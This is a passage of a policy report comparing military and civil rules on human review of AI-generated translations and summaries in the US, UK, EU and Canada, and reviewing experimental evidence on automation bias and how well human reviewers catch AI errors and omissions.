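Since December 2025, Section 6602 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 has also required the heads of American intelligence agencies to "track and evaluate performance" of AI that their agencies buy or build, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. The same article warns that models' weaknesses in languages other than English could lead agencies to mistake harmless people for threats. An agency that tracks only overall accuracy could miss this danger.

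### The duty to verify targets in war

Of the sources of rules discussed here, only the law of war covers every output used in an attack, whether a translation, a map label or a ranked list. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but its law of war manual also calls for feasible precautions.

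The duty falls on planners and commanders, and the treaty does not prescribe a method of checking or require a record. "Feasible" is usually taken to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. A platoon under fire may have to act on a machine translation because waiting for a linguist could lead to deaths, while a headquarters planning a strike days ahead can wait an hour for one.

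Automation makes it harder to judge whether a closer look at a target was feasible. Suppose software raises the number of proposed targets from 10 a day to 300 while the staff stays the same size. Each target now gets a thirtieth of the time, and an officer could say that a closer look was not feasible. The obvious reply is that the headquarters caused the shortage by accepting all 300 proposals, when it could have examined 10 properly and left the rest.

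Software can also make some checks easier. A different model can produce a second translation in seconds, and the analyst could use any disagreements between the two to see where a linguist is needed. When a check is that quick, it is hard to argue that it was not feasible. It does not replace the linguist, though, because two models can make the same mistake.

### The British approach

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main rules on AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. They apply to AI across defence, whereas Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so they cover tools that rank targets or summarise documents. Teams must assess and document a system's ethical risks throughout its life, and riskier projects need more senior approval. Senior officers with specific responsibility for AI oversee this work in the main parts of the ministry.

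JSP 936 closes the gap in scope left by the American rules, but it mostly governs systems rather than individual outputs. A British team could test a translation tool carefully, record the risks and get approval, and an analyst could still pass on a bad translation. How well the policy prevents that depends on the procedures each team writes for its users.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who checks | Against what | Record |
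| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Developing or fielding an autonomous weapon | Senior officials | Test results and policy requirements | Reviews and approvals |
| Marine Corps guidance | Any use of a generative AI output | The user | Not specified | List of tools; no log of checks |
| Instruction 5400.19 | AI-generated information for public release | Reviewers named in a plan | Attribution, authoritative and current sources (suggested) | Metadata on AI use and review |
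| Intelligence directives 203 and 206 | Distribution of an analytic report | Analysts and their reviewers | Cited sources | Source notes in the report |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Planning or deciding on an attack | Planners and commanders | Whatever is feasible | None specified |
| JSP 936 (UK) | Developing or using AI in defence | Project teams, with senior approval | Ethical and safety requirements | Risk assessments and approvals |

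### Rules the Pentagon can waive

Most of the American rules in the table are policy, which the executive branch can change without asking Congress. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which include Directive 3000.09, the Marine Corps guidance and Instruction 5400.19. The strategy also aims to put the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. Contracts must allow the Pentagon any lawful use of a model, so it cannot count on a supplier's restrictions to prevent uses that are lawful but risky.

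Faster approval can reduce translation errors, because a six-month-old model makes more of them than its successor. But a 30-day target leaves little time to test how a new model handles a particular dialect or radio recordings, and the strategy is not a substitute for a rule on who checks the text.

Congress has begun to write requirements that such a board cannot waive. The 2026 defence authorisation act became law on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Its section 1533 creates a team from several parts of the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The department's use of a model triggers an assessment using tests the team sets, and the assessments become the record.

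A good framework could help greatly with language outputs if it reported error rates separately for each language and task. But it would cover only testing, so nobody would have a duty to check what a model wrote after it passed. The framework did not yet exist when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote their memo in 2026, and they urged the Pentagon to fund more testing in the meantime.

### What Congress proposed for 2027

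In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next authorisation act with much more specific rules. The Arms Control Association describes what they would require of autonomous weapons and military AI:

- Human operators can supervise the system, intervene, and stop it.
- Fail-safe mechanisms allow a switch to manual control.
- The people in control receive adequate monitoring data.
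- The system keeps records of target selection data and logic.

The draft would also write the existing weapons review into law, ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and create a repository of incidents. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer explain that Senator Mark Kelly's provision on "ultimate human responsibility" would stop the Pentagon from removing human involvement simply by rewriting its own directive. The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the bill to the full Senate.

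For language outputs, the most valuable of these requirements would be the record of the data used to select targets. If that record included the original messages, an investigator could see which messages and summaries had fed into a target recommendation. A separate Senate bill, published on GovInfo, the US government's document site, would add a record of what human operators did, detailed enough for a review after an attack. In the dairy case, the first record would show that the translation had lost the word "might", and the second would show whether anyone had opened the original message.

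A record of a language model's "logic" is more doubtful, because the reasons the model gives may not be the real ones, whereas conventional software can log the rule it applied. The law would need to specify which inputs, settings and intermediate results a system must save, rather than only require a rationale.

The repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could reveal patterns that no single unit would see, such as a tool that repeatedly gets the names of villages wrong. However, it would miss any error or omission that nobody noticed, so it could not replace an output audit. The draft also gives the Pentagon's operational test office new work while the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

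One section of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) is titled "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs". Such a rule could do for chatbot answers what Directive 206 does for intelligence reports. Its value would depend on whether it required citations to the original record or also accepted citations to another summary.

The House version would instead have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including systems for planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI PRINT FINAL*, a subcommittee draft, the relevant section directly follows one on the rapid deployment of AI models, so the House wanted faster adoption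 as well as wider rules.

This wording would close the scope gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, since a tool that translates intercepts for a targeting team could well count as supporting a decision. But the House draft would leave the content of the guidelines to the Pentagon, which could choose a duty as vague as "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Senate's draft is stronger on what a system must do and keep, although requirements such as manual control suit a drone better than a summary. Combining the two drafts would work better than using either alone.

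Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the House provision would be a "big change". He said ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, and that this is hard to reproduce in a system whose reasoning is opaque. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, also favoured oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improved. His concern is reasonable for rules that name a particular technique or a fixed number of reviewers, but it applies less to record-keeping, which remains useful however good a model becomes.

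The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise between the two chambers' bills on 8 December 2026. It could not be established which of the provisions on human oversight, target records, incidents and decision-support systems survived. The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows no section on these subjects in the titles on procurement and research. This is weak evidence that they were dropped, because the Senate had placed its AI rules in a much later title. The compromise was still a bill when it was released, so even the provisions that survived were not yet law.

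### What the US and China said in November 2026

International statements on human control are looser than any of these rules. The most detailed one on military AI is probably the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It is not legally binding, but it covers decision-support systems and calls for training that helps personnel avoid automation bias. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China had not.

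In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The commitment was narrow and had no means of enforcement, but it was clear about what it covered.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to a Voice of America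 report that month.

Bessent's version would have required little even if it had been put in writing. A commander who approves a strike after reading a faulty briefing is involved in the decision, and so are the analyst and the briefing officer, but Bessent's version does not require any of them to compare the text with its source. Neither government has published a common definition of involvement or control that would require this comparison.

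## What do civil government rules require?

Civil rules cover more official text than military rules, but most of them regulate the software rather than its output. An agency may have to test a tool, assess its risks and let people appeal, yet an official can still act on a translation that nobody has compared with the original. The clearest exception is a US health regulation that requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations of important text. Under other rules, the strictest duties usually depend on how much an output influences a decision, so an office can avoid them by treating a summary as background.

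### The US health rule on machine translation

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finalized the current rule in April 2024. It applies to nearly all entities in the health care system, according to the National Health Law Program (2025). These include hospitals that take federal money and the state offices that run Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

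The text is section 92.201 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available as eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any one of three conditions holds:

- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

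A consent form for surgery would meet all three. A notice about the clinic's new car park would probably meet none.

eCFR's *Definitions* explains what "qualified" means. The translator must have demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages, and must be able to translate impartially and without changes, omissions or additions. Nobody can rule out an omission without reading the original, so the definition in effect also settles what the reviewer compares the translation with. The Marine Corps' instruction to "distrust and verify" leaves both points open.

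Suppose a woman writes in Haitian Creole to a state Medicaid office that her husband has not worked since March. The translation software drops the "not", and an officer refuses her application because the household seems to have a wage. The officer is unlikely to notice the mistake, but a reviewer who knows Creole would have a good chance of catching it. The HHS rule appears to cover her letter as well as the office's reply, because HHS defines written translation as translation into or from languages other than English.

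The rule still has gaps. It doesn't specify an examination or certificate, so employers can largely decide who is proficient. It doesn't require a record of who reviewed a translation or what they corrected. It's also unclear whether the rule applies when software turns the Creole letter directly into an English summary. An office could argue that a summary isn't a translation, although the officer would then be relying on even less of what the woman wrote.

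There is also no emergency exception for machine translation. In an emergency, an unqualified adult may interpret while staff look for a qualified interpreter, but a nurse who needs written discharge instructions in a rare language at night may not use unreviewed software. Some nurses will presumably use it anyway, which is understandable.

Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that HHS justified the requirement in its 2022 proposal by citing studies that found machine translation too unreliable for actual use. Those studies predate current models, which match ordinary professional translators in several major languages, so the case for reviewing every important Spanish letter is weaker than it was. The case remains strong for languages that models handle badly, but qualified translators for those languages are often scarce.

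### Is the health rule still in force?

The review requirement was in the regulations as of 20 July 2026, and there is no sign that HHS has repealed it since. *Tennessee v. Kennedy* has caused some confusion because a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in that case on 22 October 2025, but the court removed only provisions that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS (2026) confirmed in a June 2026 notice that the other provisions remain in force.

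Two later developments could still affect the translation requirement. HHS plans a new proposed rule under the same section of the Affordable Care Act. The Center for Reproductive Rights, an advocacy group, expects it to change the language on sex discrimination, but the group wrote before HHS had published the text. On 24 July 2026, HHS also amended its regulations under Title VI, an older civil rights law, to remove liability for unintended discriminatory effects, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people. That change does not repeal the translation requirement, which is a separate, specific duty. But it suggests that HHS is less interested in pursuing unintended harm, which is the kind most bad translations cause.

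The main remedy is a complaint to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, but the woman in the example would have to discover the mistake before she could complain. Unless the refusal quotes her letter, she may never learn that the office that refused her read the opposite of what she wrote.

### M-25-21, the general rule for US agencies

The health rule would not have applied if she had sent the same letter to the Social Security Administration, a federal agency outside HHS. The main rule there is M-25-21, a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget issued in 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Its strictest requirements apply to high-impact uses, in which an output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects. Having a person sign the decision does not by itself remove a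 use from this category.

M-25-21 lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on benefits, risk assessments in asylum cases, and translation for an interaction that "directly informs" an agency's decision. The Creole letter seems to fit, but the list covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. A footnote confirms that software can contribute to a listed activity without meeting that test. An agency could therefore admit that a translation informed its refusal and still argue that the decision rested mainly on the rest of the file.

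This argument is weak for translations. An officer who can't read Creole can read the letter only in English, so if the letter decided the case, the translation did too. The argument is stronger for a summary of an English file, which the officer could have read in full. The list of presumed uses also doesn't mention summaries.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. Before deployment, they must test the tool and write an impact assessment. An employee who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. After deployment, agencies must monitor performance, train operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and collect feedback. These practices should produce useful records about the tool, but none requires anyone to compare the woman's letter with its translation, and "human oversight" could mean little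 more than an officer reading the English version.

The appeals requirement is also limited. Agencies must offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and they may use an existing process. A reviewer who receives the same faulty translation could easily repeat the mistake. M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a claimant probably could not enforce the requirement in court.

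An agency's chief AI officer may waive some of the required practices after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, report it to the budget office within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary. The Pentagon's new power to waive its own AI policies seems to involve less openness.

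The exemption for pilot programs may matter more in practice. A pilot program needs the chief AI officer's approval and must be limited in scale and duration, but the agency has to apply the minimum practices only where practicable. People should be able to opt out "when possible". Those who can't may have their real applications handled with software that the agency has not fully tested.

Under M-25-21, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the minimum practices, and they must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. M-25-21 was probably still in force in late 2026, though no official statement from those months confirms it. An Interior Department policy of February 2026 builds on it, and Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype*, an undated memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, treats it as current policy. The White House can replace M-25-21 quickly, as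 it did the Biden administration's version after about a year.

M-25-21 keeps testing, assessments and appeals, so Skerry overstates the case when she argues that it puts speed and industry's interests above all else. Her point about drafting is more persuasive. The Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to write regulations, and Skerry points out that staff would have to verify every item the model relied on and then look for important evidence it missed. She thinks this would probably take longer than having experts assemble the evidence themselves. Drafting regulations is not on the list of presumed high-impact uses, although a regulation can bind millions of people.

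### The Interior Department's rule on individual outputs

Agencies can add their own rules. The Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, signed on 18 February 2026, goes further than M-25-21 by requiring staff to review every generative AI output that they put into an official document, even if its impact is low. The policy covers contractors as well as employees.

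The review requirement is weak because it applies only when someone puts AI output into a document. An employee who pastes an AI summary of a permit application into a decision memo must review the summary, but the requirement doesn't cover an employee who only reads it before refusing the permit. A more general passage requires people to validate the accuracy of outputs. That should cover the second employee too, but it would be hard to tell afterwards whether she had checked the summary.

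The policy does not require the reviewer to have any particular skill. To detect fabrications, it recommends asking the model for its references and comparing its answers with independent sources. Comparing answers with independent sources is a good check for factual questions, but asking for references is weak on its own because a model can fabricate those too. The policy never mentions the obvious check for a summary, which is to reread the original document.

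The policy says that official content that AI generated or significantly influenced "should" name the tool, even if the content is for internal deliberation. This could help later readers, who would otherwise not know that a briefing began as a machine summary. Prompts and outputs may be subject to freedom of information requests, but the policy treats keeping records of them as a best practice rather than a duty, so a rejected applicant can't obtain a summary that nobody saved.

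The Department of the Interior encourages managers to explore rewards for "responsible risk acceptance" that speeds up progress, but it does not suggest rewarding people who catch errors. This may work against careful checking.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has more detailed duties for public bodies, but the most important ones do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. For the stand-alone high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

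Annex III includes the assessment of benefit claims, several police uses, and tools that help authorities examine asylum, visa and residence applications. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections contain both of the main articles on human oversight. Some systems may have longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they already used comply.

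Article 14 mainly requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Being aware of this bias may not make people better at catching errors, and the Act does not set a minimum detection rate.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. For a translation tool, competence should include knowledge of the language, but Article 26 does not specify this. An authority could decide that a two-hour course on the software was enough. The health rule is better here because it requires a qualified translator, and software training alone does not qualify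 someone to translate Creole.

Article 26 also requires users to keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. Public authorities must comply with registration duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, and public bodies must normally assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The logs could show an auditor that an officer opened a summary at 10:02 and issued a refusal at 10:04, but not necessarily whether the officer had opened the interview transcript.

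The EU AI Act entitles people affected by a high-risk system to more information than M-25-21 does. Blue Note Logic, a compliance software company, notes that Article 26 requires the authority to tell them about the system even if it only assists in a decision. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions with serious effects. If Britain had these rules, asylum claimants might at least learn that software had summarised their interviews.

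But a translation or summary tool may not count as high-risk. Article 6 exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk, and one ground for exemption is that it performs only a preparatory task for an assessment. The Act's introductory recitals give searching files, processing text and speech, and translating initial documents as examples. The supplier assesses whether its system is exempt and must document that assessment. A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

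The recitals treat preparatory work as having very little influence on the assessment that follows, which is a poor assumption for the outputs discussed here. In the Medicaid example, the translation was entirely preparatory, yet it determined the result. The exemption makes sense for a tool that sorts files by date, because an official would quickly notice a mistake, but much less sense for a tool that rewrites the evidence in the only form the official can read.

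### Canada's rising scale of duties

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019, defines an automated decision system broadly, as technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker. A tool that summarises an applicant's file for an officer plausibly assists her judgement, so the department isn't exempt from the directive simply because she signs the decision.

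Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The score places the system on one of four levels:

| Level | Likely effect on people | Who may make the final decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | A person |
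| IV | Very high and irreversible | A person |

Other duties also increase with the level. Expert review of the system is required from level II upward, and at levels III and IV the department must give a meaningful explanation with every refusal. At every level, it must tell people how they can challenge a decision.

The scale is sensible because people need more protection against a mistaken deportation than against a late fishing licence. The higher levels require a human to make the final decision, but this gives limited protection against a bad summary. At level III, for example, an officer could decide after reading a summary that omits the applicant's strongest evidence. The directive would protect applicants better if it also required officers at the higher levels to check important passages against the file.

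### Britain's guidance and transparency records

The UK government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, gives officials ten principles. One is to keep meaningful human control at the right stages, and the Playbook advises people to validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. The Playbook is guidance rather than law, so an official who ignores it does not automatically act unlawfully, and a claimant can't appeal on that ground alone.

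The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record describes what the tool does, what data it uses, how people oversee it, and how someone can seek a review.

These records help journalists and researchers, who can ask why a department considers a tool safe. They help individuals much less, because each record covers a whole tool and does not show whose cases the tool handled. A department may also deny that a tool has a significant influence, as the Home Office could with its asylum tools.

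### Text that only informs a decision

Data protection law gives people their strongest rights over automated decisions, but those rights rarely apply to a summary or translation. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", and current UK law uses a similar test, which asks whether a person was meaningfully involved. A caseworker who reads an AI summary and then writes a refusal will usually be involved enough that the decision isn't covered. The EU's top court has extended the test to some scores that others rely on heavily, but a summary doesn't contain a score or verdict.

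The other rules differ in how much influence an output must have before they apply.

| Rule | Trigger | Who checks | Against what | Record | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US health rule | Machine translation of critical or technical text, or where accuracy is essential | A qualified human translator | The original (implied) | None for individual reviews | Complaint to HHS |
| M-25-21 | Output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects | The agency, with an internal reviewer | Expected real-world results | Impact assessment, waivers | Human review and appeal, "when appropriate" |
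| Interior policy | Output goes into an official document | Staff, with no set qualification | Independent sources (suggested) | Citation of the tool; other records suggested | Feedback, information requests |
| EU AI Act (mostly from December 2027) | A listed high-risk use that is not exempt | Competent, trained overseers | Not specified for individual outputs | System logs, registration | Notice, explanation |
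| Canada's directive | System assists or replaces an official's judgement | Depends on the impact level | Not specified for individual outputs | Published impact assessment | Explanation, existing appeals |
| UK transparency standard | Tool significantly influences decisions or deals with the public | Not specified | Not specified | One public record per tool | Existing appeals |

The health rule and the Interior policy cover text that only informs a decision, because they apply however much or little the text influences it. Canada's directive probably covers such text too, if the text helps an officer judge an individual case. M-25-21, the EU AI Act and the UK standard may or may not cover it, depending on how the agency or supplier describes the tool's role.

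Influence on a decision is a poor test for whether rules should apply to this kind of software, because it varies from one user to the next. A caseworker with time to spare may read the full transcript and barely glance at the summary, while a colleague with six decisions due may read only the summary and rely mainly on it. An agency that classifies the tool once, before deployment, will misclassify it for one of them.

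The health rule avoids this problem because it depends on how important the text is, which an office can judge before anyone reads the translation. A similar rule for summaries might require a check whenever the original contains a claimant's account of persecution or the reason for a refusal. This would take more staff time than M-25-21 does, and a department with 70,000 cases would have good reason to ask which passages need checking.

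### Exemptions for national security

Most of these protections weaken or disappear when the user is a soldier or an intelligence officer. M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems. Intelligence agencies also don't have to follow its minimum practices for high-impact AI in their other systems, although the Office of Management and Budget encourages them to. The Pentagon does not have to list its individual uses of AI in the public inventory.

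Some civil rules still apply to the Pentagon, because US law excludes routine administrative systems, such as those for payroll and personnel, from the definition of a national security system. M-25-21 would probably apply if a Pentagon office used a chatbot's summary as a principal basis for dismissing a civilian employee, but probably not if a planner used the same chatbot to summarise intercepts for a strike. For national security systems, M-25-21 refers agencies to other policies, including Directive 3000.09, which does not cover most software that only writes text.

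Some secrecy is justified. If an intelligence service published which dialects it translates badly, its targets could switch to those dialects. That is a reason to classify test results and audits, but not to skip them, since a linguist with the right clearance can check a secret translation without publishing anything.

The EU AI Act excludes systems provided or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. A translation tool built for an army therefore comes under the Act if a police force later uses it for ordinary law enforcement.

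Text produced by exempt software can pass into civil use more easily than the software itself can. Suppose an intelligence service translates a phone call with exempt software and sends the English version to an immigration office, which refuses a residence permit because of it. Because the office received a document and may not have used an AI system, Article 26 would probably not require it to check the translation or tell the applicant that a machine produced it.

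## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human reviewers catch some errors, but too few for their check to be the only safeguard. In recent experiments, professionals who would have been right on their own often switched to a wrong answer after software suggested it. Omissions are a particular problem. In one study, clinicians found only about half of the omissions, even though they had the source record beside them. Most of this evidence comes from doctors and benefits advisers. There seem to be no published trials in which intelligence analysts check machine translations or asylum caseworkers check machine summaries, so the findings apply to those jobs only by analogy.

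### Early doubts about human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; journal version 2022) makes the best-known case against relying on human checks. Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also warned that such policies can make matters worse, because a faulty tool looks acceptable once a person is nominally in charge of it. Governments have kept writing such policies, including the EU AI Act and the American memorandum M-25-21, which both rely partly on human oversight.

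Green wrote before officials had chatbots, and much of his evidence concerned risk scores and similar predictions. The largest experiment in a national security setting also predates those chatbots. Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023 preprint, published 2024) showed pictures of aircraft to about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

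People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the average participant identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. The experiment shows who is willing to defer to a machine, but it doesn't test how well a competent person spots the machine's mistakes.

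### Are soldiers better at it?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9% for the civilians. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

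The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they read that it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

This is encouraging, and military training may be part of the reason. But the percentages probably make both groups look more resistant than they were. Each person saw five easier aircraft, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced roughly 520 rounds with AI advice on an easier aircraft. The paper counts 516, so its totals seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and the cadet had no reason to switch.

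Checking was also easier in this task than it is for most language outputs. For the easier aircraft, a cadet could find the right answer by comparing the picture with a guide, but an analyst with an English translation of a message in a language she can't read has no such guide.

### Caseworkers and doctors given wrong advice

Professionals who read a chatbot's suggestions have done worse. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group answered without help, and everyone else saw a chatbot suggestion with each question. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong to vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

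The table shows the share of correct answers on the 35 questions that came with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion seems to have misled at least three in five of the caseworkers who would otherwise have been right. That figure is rough because only four of the questions were easy, but wrong suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of difficulty. The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with a poor chatbot about as often as with a good one.

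The researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the results show which errors people can detect from memory. Caseworkers would presumably do better if they had the rules in front of them and time to read them.

Doctors in a 2025 trial in Pakistan did worse when an AI gave them wrong advice, even though they could look things up. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 85%. If these averages cover all six cases, as they seem to, the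 gap was about twice as large on the three cases with faulty recommendations.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a detection rate. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their own. In 48 decisions the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). That is a small number of cases, and the doctors had an advantage over most reviewers because they had already worked out an answer.

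No randomised trial of lawyers seems to exist, but court records show that many people skip even simple checks, such as looking up a reference. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing every year despite penalties. Some of the filers had no lawyer. The count can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many fabricated citations people removed before filing.

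### Why reviewers miss errors

Users of a reliable tool come to see checking as a waste of time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice to doctors, gives the same warning about language models. If one translation in 200 has a serious error, an analyst who reads 50 a day will encounter one about every four working days, and she may well stop looking for them.

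A better model can still be safer overall, even if reviewers trust it more and catch a smaller share of its faults. In the earlier example, four faulty outputs in 100 got past the reviewer. If a new model produces only two faulty outputs in 100, fewer than two get through, even if reviewers notice only 20% of the faults. But the reviewers now contribute less, so an office that still counts on them to catch most errors overestimates its safety.

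People are also especially likely to accept automated advice without checking it when they have a lot on their minds, according to research on aviation, medicine and the military described in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). In *Losing the Loop* (2026), an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano argue that the pace of operations leaves officers less time to reflect, and that a tool's good record makes them question it less. They offer no data, but both points fit the experimental evidence.

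There is less evidence on whether fluent writing hides errors from reviewers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* treats it as established that fluent explanations make a model seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says only that fluent text plausibly worsens automation bias, and notes that none of the studies it found tested this directly. The bilingual raters marked down Gemini's translations only after reading what to look for, which is some evidence that good prose hides errors. However, they did not have to make any decisions based on the translations.

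Access to the source record probably matters more than any of this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. Pathologists can verify it relatively easily because they have the tissue image itself. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The pathologists were specialists looking at images, so the result may not carry over to text. An analyst who doesn't know Tagalog can't check a translation against the Tagalog original, and might catch almost no well-written mistranslations.

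### Why omissions are harder

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects the few published figures on how well people catch omissions. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, which the paper describes as an optimistic upper limit. In another, 12 radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words, averaging 62%. That task was easier because a reader could tell from the text itself that a word was missing.

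A second model may not be able to replace the human reviewer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested three language models on lists of correct answers to a vocabulary task, some with wrong entries added and others with correct entries removed. The two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest found 38% of the missing entries, but it also suggested an average of more than five unnecessary entries for each list that was already complete. All three models were old by 2026, and newer ones may do better.

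Software is more promising when it suggests possible omissions and leaves the judgement to a person. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that compares a hospital record with an AI-written summary and lists what may be missing. Two clinicians independently reviewed the top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. Both confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the summaries, compared with only 12 when a language model was used as the judge.

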